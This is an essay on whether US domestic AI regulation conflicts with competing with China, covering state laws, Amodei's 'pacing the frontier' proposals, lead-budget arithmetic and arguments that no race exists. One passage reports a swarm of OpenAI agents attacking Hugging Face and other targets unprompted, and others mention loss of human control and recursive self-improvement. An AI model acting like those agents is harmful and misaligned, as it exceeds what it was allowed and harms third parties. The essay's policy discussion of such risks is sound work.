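Some critics accuse the race argument's supporters of bad faith. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told NPR that David Sacks wanted "it both ways", because he opposed the Utah bill on security grounds but had pushed to loosen chip controls. The former Republican senator Mitt Romney similarly criticized skipping safeguards to stay ahead of China while selling it the chips (KSL, *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*). Selling chips to China is consistent with Sacks's aim of having the world run on American technology, which weakens the charge.

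Giving up a valuable domestic rule is therefore a poor way to protect the lead while better instruments go unused, but this doesn't show that domestic rules are harmless. The argument is more useful to Congress than to a state legislator, who has no power over chip exports or visas and must take federal policy as it is.

### Small effects

Alexander's main argument is that the burden of safety laws is small compared with the American lead. He divides the race into compute, models and applications, and says the American advantage is mainly in compute, which carries over to models. He estimates that the 2025 safety laws, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, add about 1 per cent to training costs, compared with a roughly tenfold American advantage in compute.

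He is less reassuring about rules that could discourage organisations from using AI. He thinks China means to accept somewhat weaker models and win by putting them into factories, drones and public services sooner. A law like Colorado's original 2024 act therefore worries him more than a safety test at OpenAI. The act required yearly impact assessments from organisations that used AI in important decisions. It would have applied to small businesses and hospitals, some of which might have avoided AI altogether.

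Cox wants to regulate use and leave development to the companies competing with China, while Alexander thinks rules for developers would set the US back little and rules for users could set it back a lot. They can both be right about their own examples, because "use" covers very different things. A sexualised chatbot for teenagers contributes nothing to industrial or military strength, while a hospital scheduling system contributes something. The distinction between development and use is therefore too coarse for judging how a rule affects the race.

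In 2023, other versions of the size argument relied on China being far behind. According to CSET's summary of *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Helen Toner argued that fears that regulation would give China the lead were overblown, because Chinese language models lagged and depended heavily on American research. *Regulate or Compete?* also concluded that the American lead was large enough to allow time for guardrails. These arguments weaken as the gap narrows, whereas Alexander's depends mostly on the compute advantage.

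Sheehan's evidence comes from China, whose 2023 regulation on generative AI makes developers put thousands of questions on sensitive topics to a model before its public release. The model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of them. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others turned to industrial applications instead. Yet Chinese models went from far behind to competitive while the regulation was in force, which shows that a heavily regulated country need not fall behind. China might still have caught up sooner without the rules. A follower can also learn from the leader through spillover (the passage of AI knowledge through papers, released models, copying, hiring or theft), while a leader has fewer people to learn from.

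Some rules may even help the United States compete. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2025) argues that the race depends on who gets people to use AI. She cites surveys in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, and 81 per cent of respondents say laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI. She argues that China can mandate adoption, but the United States has to persuade people to use AI. She therefore wants Congress to pass federal standards before overriding conflicting state laws. Jianli Yang, writing in the National Interest in July 2025, makes a similar case for federal rules and applies it to customers abroad.

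Credit cards provide a precedent. *Regulate or Compete?* describes how Congress limited cardholders' liability for fraud in 1974, which increased public trust and gave payment networks a reason to invest in detecting fraud. Dorsey's surveys are weaker evidence, because people who say a law would reassure them may not change what they do. It also isn't obvious that compulsion explains why so many Chinese respondents think well of AI. If she is right, though, the strong form of the separability claim is wrong, because the race becomes a reason to adopt certain rules.

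### The claim applied to seven measures

How separate the two questions are depends on the rule. The table uses the four prizes described at the start: reaching superhuman AI first, adoption, having the world run on American technology, and military advantage.

| Measure | Prize it could affect | Are the questions separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rules for children | None to any great extent | Yes, almost in the strong form |
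| Labels on deepfakes | None to any great extent | Yes, almost in the strong form |
| Incident reporting | Superhuman AI, slightly | Yes, in the weak form |
| Pre-release testing | Superhuman AI and foreign sales | In the weak form, if tests are short |
| Limits on open-weight release | Helps with superhuman AI, hurts foreign influence | No |
| Halt to data-centre building | All four | No |
| Pause in frontier training | Superhuman AI and military advantage | No |

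**Chatbot rules for children.** Fiefia's proposals in Utah included hourly reminders to minors that they are not talking to a human, a ban on content that promotes suicide or sexual behaviour, and crisis resources for users in danger (News From The States, *White House blocks Utah AI bill*). A company could comply by checking ages and filtering the finished product's output, without changing how it trains its models. Some teenagers would spend less time on the product, which would affect the company's revenue but hardly affect the national lead. Domestic rules would be harder to separate from competition if a law made the developer of a general model liable for every chatbot that others built on it.

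Labeling AI-generated images, including deepfakes, takes little computing power, and China already requires labels on AI-generated content. People can often remove the labels, but that is a concern about whether the rule works, not about competition with China.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (2023) lists incident reporting among the measures that need not slow American progress. Reporting mainly takes staff time. A public report could show a foreign intelligence service where a laboratory is vulnerable, so the government might have to keep some details secret. This risk is a reason to write the rule carefully, and it is a small case in which competition should influence domestic law.

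Pre-release testing, like the access scheme in Trump's June order, can delay a product without delaying research on the next one. Stein-Perlman points out that a rule requiring what the leading laboratories already do slows them little but also adds little safety. The strong form of the case for separation fails here, because how long a delay is acceptable depends partly on the length of the American lead.

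**Limits on open-weight release.** Chinese laboratories can download American open-weight models, so Stein-Perlman expects limits on sharing model weights to slow foreign developers more than American ones. The limits would also lead more of the world's developers to build on Chinese models, which already lead in downloads. A legislator might adopt the rule for domestic reasons, such as preventing misuse by criminals, but it would still affect the race. Whether it helps the United States depends on whether the goal is to slow foreign developers or to have more of the world build on American models.

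**A halt to data-centre building.** American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to Colin Kahl in Foreign Affairs. A national halt would stop that advantage from growing at home, although companies could build more abroad. One town's refusal has much less effect, because the developer can go to another town. Many of the voters' complaints have narrower remedies. A bill that Hickenlooper supports would speed up approval of energy projects and make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. It follows Tinbergen's method, with one instrument for household bills and another for the supply of power. The Senate voted 73 to 25 in November to begin debating it.

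If only American companies paused frontier training, their lead would shrink by about the length of the pause, or by less to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American discoveries. The advocacy group Pause AI accepts that a pause affects competition, since it asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. A new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning for a halt to all frontier development so that Congress has time to legislate, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Preventing harm through such a pause might well be worth the lost lead, but its supporters have to show that and can't treat competition with China as a separate question.

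Hickenlooper's own position has the same difficulty. He wants America to have the best frontier AI, but he has also said that "maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited". He was apparently referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If that process works as well as its proponents expect, a country that limited it while others did not could fall behind quickly.

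### Whether small rules add up

Opponents of regulation can accept that one rule is a small burden and still object to the combined burden of many. The states enacted well over a hundred AI laws in 2025. If each of fifty rules slowed a company by 1 per cent, and the effects multiplied, the company would work at about 60 per cent of its original speed (0.99⁵⁰).

In practice, burdens rarely multiply so simply. Most of the 2025 laws do not apply to frontier developers, and where several do, one safety team and one set of documents can often satisfy them all. But the objection is right that the combined burden could be large even if each rule's burden is small. The remedy is to estimate the total and remove duplicate or low-value rules, through a single federal law if necessary. Rejecting every new rule would also block the valuable ones.

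The other half of the objection is that a law requiring a published safety plan makes the next law easier to pass, because it creates an office, a definition of "frontier developer" and a lobby. Alexander replied in 2025 that the next requests he had heard of were for outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips, which might add another 1 per cent. He was right about audits, which Illinois now requires. But demands have grown well past his estimate. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and other lawmakers want some companies to keep a "kill switch".

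Small rules can also prevent larger ones. *Regulate or Compete?* cites the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which followed poorly enforced safety rules and set off a backlash that badly damaged Japan's nuclear industry. Alexander expects something similar if an AI system causes even a modest disaster, so a light rule that makes such a disaster less likely may prevent a much heavier rule later. Nobody knows how often small rules prevent large ones or how often they lead to them. But a legislature that has passed a reporting law can still vote down a ban, and Alexander concedes that the threat from China is a relevant objection to proposals that would slow American AI substantially.

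## The case that a lead buys time for caution at home

Large slowdowns are the hardest measures to separate from competition with China. Some people who want one accept this connection and argue that a country can safely slow down only by as much as it is ahead, so the United States should widen its lead over China to have time for caution at home. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the best-known holder of this view, wrote in September 2026 that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, quotes the passage in order to criticise it.

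On this view, the United States can give up part of its lead to allow for caution at home. If the best American models are *L* months ahead and the country wants to stay at least *R* months ahead for its own security, it can accept *L* − *R* months of delay. If American progress slows by a fraction *f* while China keeps its speed, the lead will shrink to *R* after (*L* − *R*)/*f* months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average lead of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. If the lead is seven months and *R* is zero, a complete stop would use up the lead in seven months, and a slowdown of a quarter would use it up in 28.

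### From the entente to pacing

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", an alliance of democracies that would use its lead to gain military superiority and bargaining power. He did not yet present the lead as a way to allow slower development.

He added that purpose in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, so they could build powerful AI more carefully and still build it first. At home, though, he wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger.

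By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that outside testers examine them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The essay also proposed that a coalition of democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Amodei rejected the idea, close to David Sacks's, that policy should aim to spread American technology worldwide. He thinks AI will matter to geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did, and that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

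*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, went further, with Amodei now wanting the industry to slow the rate at which models improve. He gave two reasons. The first was that recursive self-improvement had been speeding up AI research across the industry since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over much of the internet.

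He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
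3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the extra time would have been of little use. Models were then too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that safety researchers would have needed to study. Current models show plenty of it, and he believes "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

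### Why pacing comes with chip controls

A seven-month lead is too short to provide an extra year or two. If the budget argument is right, the United States can get that much time only if its lead grows or China slows down too. Amodei wants the lead to grow and China to slow down.

He first claims that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he writes that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the safety risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if those projects succeeded in controlling their AI, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. By this reasoning, the United States must not slow down by more than its lead, and it has reason to increase that lead.

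Amodei wants to widen the American lead by refusing China advanced chips, cracking down on chip smuggling and stopping unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. He expects these measures, if carried out well, to widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a hostile article from the Russian state outlet.

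The chip measures limit what Chinese laboratories can do by themselves, and the distillation measures limit what they can take from American ones. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the American compute advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation lets China close about half of that gap. Stopping distillation completely might therefore bring the lead to about a year, which would be just long enough for the shorter of Amodei's two periods if the United States kept none of its lead in reserve. The lead would take time to grow, because Chinese laboratories would keep what they had already learned.

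Distillation also weakens the assumption that China would keep its speed. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save effort. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The article concludes that the United States could slow down, perhaps without any agreement with China, and lose less of its lead than many people assume.

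The more China depends on American models, the more an American slowdown slows China too. That dependence is good news for anyone who wants pacing, but it complicates Amodei's package. If the United States managed to end the dependence, its lead would grow, but each month of American delay would then use up closer to a full month of that lead. The package still makes sense if it adds more to the lead than the extra amount that delay would use up, which nobody seems to have estimated.

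### The American reception

Amodei's main competitors agreed with him within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to admit independent evaluators too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay came out (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Nvidia sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep from China, so Huang had a commercial reason to object to that part of the plan as well.

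The economics blogger Noah Smith writes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on the risks of AI, and that Bernie Sanders planned a ban on superintelligence that would carry 20-year prison sentences. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Trump refused to slow down, Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump and Amodei both want to stop China from catching up, but they disagree about the purpose of that lead.

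Other critics distrusted Amodei himself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for market share produces bad outcomes but objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

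Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

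### How far ahead is far enough

In a critique published by ChinaTalk in December 2026, Qian argues that nobody says how large the lead has to be. During her trip to Washington, several people told her that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was enough, no one had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. Amodei wants the lead "as large as possible", which also doesn't specify how large would be enough.

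In terms of the budget, Qian objects that *R* has no fixed value. If the reserve that Americans think they need grows whenever the lead does, *L* − *R* stays at zero and the time for caution never comes. "Get ahead first" then becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Sacks's view of the lead shows how this can happen. He sees no time to spare in a lead of about the same size as the one Amodei thinks leaves some time for caution. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

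Qian thinks the required lead keeps growing because people judge China by much more than its models. Benchmarks have consistently put Chinese models months behind, but since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 many Americans have suspected that benchmarks miss some Chinese advantage. She identifies six perceptions that feed this suspicion, three about AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three about its outputs (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and adoption). For each, she asks whether it could change who leads at the frontier during a slowdown.

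**Talent.** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, though some prominent researchers have left American companies to lead Chinese ones. Leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and a shortage of compute makes it harder for their researchers to try out ideas. The retention figure, from Qian, leaves out people who never went to the United States, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's best graduates stay at home. But such a gradual shift is unlikely to decide who leads within a year or two.

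China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Power is also of little use for AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but it doesn't make up for the lack of advanced ones.

Qian disputes the common belief that mass surveillance gives Chinese companies better training data, arguing that American and Chinese laboratories start from much the same public internet, of which only about 1.1 per cent is in Chinese. A growing share of progress comes from later stages of training, which need specialised data that surveillance doesn't supply and that Chinese laboratories still buy.

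She attributes these beliefs to a few recurring errors, such as reading a government plan as an achievement or taking one successful company as typical of the country. Her explanation is persuasive for the three beliefs about inputs. The other three are harder to dismiss, because someone who mainly wants the United States to lead in adoption or foreign sales is right to care about them. But they are poor reasons to oppose a slowdown at the frontier unless it would also affect adoption or sales.

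Amodei can partly answer Qian's charge. He never said that the United States must finish widening its lead before it acts, and Anthropic let evaluators in without waiting for new chip controls. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei argues in Part 2 that the American lead is already large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says. Qian's charge therefore fits the people she met in Washington better than it fits Amodei, but his formula gives them no reason to stop asking for a larger lead.

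### Who would spend the lead

A larger lead makes AI safer only if the companies that hold it use the time for safety. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes a related plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). As Buterin describes it, Scott Alexander's view is that careful companies should build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then work on its safety and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is functionally the same as an openly nationalist plan to dominate AI, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side start by speeding up AI development.

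Alexander's plan, as Buterin describes it, concerns a lead over other companies. A national lead is harder to use for caution, because no single company controls it. If Anthropic takes three months for safety work, OpenAI can use those months to build a stronger model. Anthropic would then be in a weaker position against OpenAI, while frontier AI would still have advanced and the American lead over China would be as large as before. American companies were ahead of China throughout the years when, by Amodei's own account, capabilities advanced faster than the work of preventing risks.

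Amodei answers the historical point by arguing that time was less useful when models were too weak to learn from. He answers the commercial one by arguing that rules should bind all frontier companies, which is why he wants coordination among them and now a federal law. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Voluntary steps have already proved weaker than promised. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have admitted evaluators but not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei also concedes that being the leading company "accelerates the field". Without a law, then, there is little reason to expect companies to use a wider lead to improve safety.

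### Whether a wider lead hardens China

Amodei's third step needs Chinese cooperation, but his chip policy is designed to hold China back. A Chinese commentator quoted by Sputnik called the combination contradictory. It could create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that raised the possibility that China would move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

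Milder forms of retaliation are more likely. NDTV describes the risk that Beijing would respond to new American restrictions by cutting supplies of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. There is also distrust among the people who build Chinese models. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

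Amodei's answer is to combine export controls with an offer to China. His coalition would admit countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. But members must reject AI-powered repression, so China's leaders would have to change how they govern before receiving the benefits. In Part 2 he proposes coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline shows that the two governments can agree on something while the controls are in force. But neither side gives up much by having it, so it is weak evidence that China would accept a slower pace while the United States was trying to keep it behind.

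A defender of Amodei could add that if an approach to China failed, the United States would be no worse off, because it would still have its lead. That is true only if the measures that widened the lead did not provoke retaliation.

### What a usable threshold would specify

Qian's objection would be much weaker if supporters of a larger lead said in advance how they would measure the lead and how large it must be, and committed to act once it reached that size.

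The metric has to specify which capability the lead is in. Bauschard points out that one country can be ahead in cyber offence while the other is ahead in robotics, and that a higher benchmark score need not change what either can do to the other. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in terms of AI above a specified capability level within a given jurisdiction, and a threshold could use the same level. The threshold would also have to specify which models count. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured American lead because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. Nathan Lambert, an AI writer, doubts in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that anyone can measure the frontier. If he is right, the threshold would need a range and an independent body to judge it.

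An estimate of the lead needed should include both the planned delay and the reserve, meaning the lead that remains afterward. Someone who wants to spend four months on safety and still be six months ahead needs a lead of ten months. Stating the two parts separately would show whether a demand for more time came from a greater need for safety work or from a greater fear of China.

The commitment should name who acts, what they do and when they may stop. For example, Congress could require every frontier developer to complete four months of additional safety work before training a more capable model, once an independent body has found a lead of ten months in two successive quarters. The duty would lapse if the lead fell below six months. A public threshold gives China a reason to hide its best models so that the United States keeps slowing down, although ChinaTalk finds that Chinese laboratories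 currently tend to rush to release theirs. A later Congress could raise the threshold, but it would have to do so openly and explain what had changed.

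## The case that there is no race to win

People who want light rules so that America can win the AI race with China and people who want to use an American lead for safety work both think that being ahead is extremely valuable. Other writers think this belief comes largely from calling the competition a race. If nobody can win, delaying American companies by a few weeks can't cause a decisive loss. Legislators can then weigh a rule's drawbacks against its benefits, as they would for a rule on medicines or cars, and most of the supposed conflict between competing abroad and regulating at home disappears.

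The fullest version of this argument comes from two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Their article and related works contain four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others:

- AI development has no finish line.
- AI knowledge spreads so quickly that leads are short.
- AI markets do not reward the first company with lasting dominance.
- Describing AI as a race can start one.

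Arbel and Tokson think an American lead in AI resembles a lead in any other competitive global industry, which governments value but don't suspend ordinary regulation to protect.

### Cars, the Moon and the bomb

Cars and computers did not make the countries that first developed them dominant, and Scott Alexander expects the same of AI if it is only as important as they were. He makes this comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 existed. Karl Benz and Henry Ford grew rich from cars, and Mannheim and Detroit still make them, but Toyota and Tesla now matter as much as the pioneers' companies, and every developed country has cars. The centre of chip manufacturing is likewise now Taiwan, far from where the pioneers of computing worked.

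In its Action Plan, the Trump administration prefers to compare the AI race to the space race. The space race had a finish line, which Arbel and Tokson call a "flag-on-the-Moon moment". They see nothing like it in AI, where each country keeps accumulating capabilities. The Moon landing also gave the United States less than the plan's talk of dominance suggests, since the Soviet Union remained a rival superpower for two more decades.

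The atomic bomb is a harder case for the critics. Alexander accepts that it was a true race, because a country either had the bomb or did not, and there was no slightly worse version that could destroy half a city. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber. When the United States built one, its rivals still had less stealthy planes, and a country two years behind in AI would similarly still have AI.

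The China analyst Dan Wang argues in his *2025 letter* that Chinese laboratories are close enough behind that the United States would probably not keep a monopoly on superintelligence, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb". Sam Roggeveen replies in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the Second World War would surely have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He finds it less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered much in the Cold War.

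Both are right about the period they have in mind. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, and did not stop Moscow from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. A brief lead was much more valuable to a country already fighting a total war than to one unwilling to start another. The United States and China are not at war, so the Cold War is the closer comparison, unless one of them is prepared to use a lead in AI as a weapon.

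### Whether a brief lead could be enough

Arbel and Tokson see only three ways to win a military AI race permanently: conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits. They consider all three catastrophic and immoral, and they ask anyone who means any of these by "winning" to say so publicly.

Some people do mean roughly this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls their view the dominance doctrine and sets out its steps. AI systems first take over AI research, so the leading country's advantage begins to grow by itself. That country then develops new weapons and defences, such as missile interceptors good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence or cyberattacks that prevent retaliation. Finally, it uses or threatens force to shut down every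 other AI programme. On this view, even a short lead could be enough, because the leading country would use it to make its advantage permanent.

This is the strongest reply to the claim that AI has no finish line. It also weakens Alexander's comparison with the stealth bomber, because gradual technical progress can have sudden military effects. A nuclear deterrent stays largely intact against a missile defence that stops nine warheads in ten, but is lost if the defence improves enough to stop them all. Arbel and Tokson's moral objection gives Americans a good reason not to attack China, but it doesn't address any fear they have that China would attack first.

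Their practical objection is stronger. Many Chinese nuclear systems, like American and Russian ones, are not connected to networks, so even a very advanced AI might be unable to disable them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if superintelligent AI planned them. Nobody can test these arguments against AI systems that don't exist, but they suggest that the dominance doctrine works only if several separate breakthroughs arrive before the rival can respond.

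Recursive self-improvement would make that more likely. But Arbel and Tokson argue that it would give a lasting lead only if its returns were exponential, and that technologies normally have diminishing returns. They expect chips, factories and electricity to limit progress, and rivals to catch up once their own systems begin improving themselves. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, adds that a highly intelligent system would still need to run experiments to learn new things about the world, which takes time (the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*).

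Amodei reports that self-improvement has begun, but these reasons for doubt remain because it could still slow down. They don't rule out a finish line, though. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* is among the best-known attacks on race framing, concedes in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The first claim is therefore true of AI so far, but it may not remain true.

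### Knowledge that leaks

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. Reasoning models use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, and researchers had long speculated that this would help. Competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, so they could invest in it with more confidence. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

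Arbel and Tokson consider this the most important example of spillover. A leader takes the risk of finding out what works, and followers avoid repeating its failures. Something similar happened within the United States when Google published the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017 and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson conclude that American acceleration may help China advance rather than leave it behind.

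Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. Both technologies depend on enormous investment and manufacturing skills that people can't learn from a paper. AI models spread more easily, but companies train and run them on chips made with that same lithography. The claim that leads are short is therefore more convincing for ideas than for the capacity to use them at scale. Arbel and Tokson accept that a sustained lead might come from chips, data centres and power.

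In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether removing rules would help a country win it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and identifies three assumptions behind that belief: leads last, rules seriously slow innovation, and extra speed makes a country safer. He rejects all three. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

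Abiri's argument against the third assumption adds the most to the debate. If a new capability reaches other countries and private groups within months, the United States soon has to defend against it. A country that has stopped screening orders for synthetic DNA, or testing whether models can help people make biological weapons, is more exposed to the technology it hurried to build. When countries drop their safeguards out of fear of each other, all of them become less secure, which explains the paper's title.

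Fast spillover reduces both what the United States gains from speed and what an American rule on models can achieve alone, because a criminal whom an American model refuses to help may be able to download a foreign one with weaker safeguards. DNA screening avoids this problem because a laboratory in the United States can refuse a dangerous order whichever country built the model that designed the sequence. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger for rules on the steps between a model's answer and physical harm than for rules on American models by themselves.

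### Customers who can leave

Arbel and Tokson doubt David Sacks's hope that customers who build on American technology will stay with it, giving the United States lasting influence. Lasting dominance in technology often comes from network effects, which make a product, such as a social network, more useful as more people use it. Language models have few network effects, and many users switch between models for a lower price or greater convenience. A senior Google engineer titled an internal memo "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", where a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's customers. Graylin says that the top position on benchmarks changes every week or two and that holding it so briefly is "almost meaningless".

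But Alexander's own example of computers partly supports Sacks. Nobody won a computer race in the sense of gaining power over other countries, but American companies still supply much of the world's operating systems and cloud services. Changing cloud providers, or rewriting software for a different make of chip, is usually harder than switching to a different model. The claim about markets is therefore more plausible for models than for the chips and services they run on. Arbel and Tokson admit that both sides have strong arguments and that durable advantages could still develop.

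Easy switching is mostly good for domestic rules. If a safety test delays an American model by a month, its maker may lose a month of sales to a rival but can win those customers back with its next release. A reputation for reliability may also attract them. Arbel and Tokson want American AI to lead in safety and reliability as well as capability.

### A race that talk can start

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". An article in Transformer, based on research he co-wrote, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended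 a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI in the United States. China's AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for its national AI strategy, does not mention AGI.

Arbel and Tokson describe talk of an AI race as a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. If American leaders say they must dominate AI and spend accordingly, Chinese leaders have reason to feel threatened and spend more themselves. Americans can then cite the Chinese spending as proof that the race was real all along, and the security dilemma continues.

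There is some evidence for this, though most of Transformer's evidence about China is anecdotal. The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025, around the time of an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant in a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The effect on American decisions is easier to see. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered the armed forces to build AI into various military systems on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

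Neither the companies' motives nor the American origin of the race story can settle whether China is racing. The argument is also most useful while China is still undecided. If race talk has already persuaded Beijing to compete for superintelligence, legislators now face a real race, and dropping the metaphor in Washington will not end it.

Commercial competition also drives haste in AI development. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers even if US policymakers ignored China. A law that applied to all American developers could moderate that competition without Chinese consent.

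### What the critics still accept

Despite their titles, these works deny different things. Alexander rejects the idea of a race in every case except a sudden leap to superhuman AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes a narrower claim, that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. Others accept that the United States and China are competing hard and deny only that the competition has a single prize.

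Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, belongs to this last group. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he argues that the competition is splitting into separate contests over models, computing infrastructure, global standards, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and vehicles. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology and put AI into factories. An earlier essay by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counts at least five races. Kahl therefore accepts that the two countries are rivals but rejects the idea of a single finish line.

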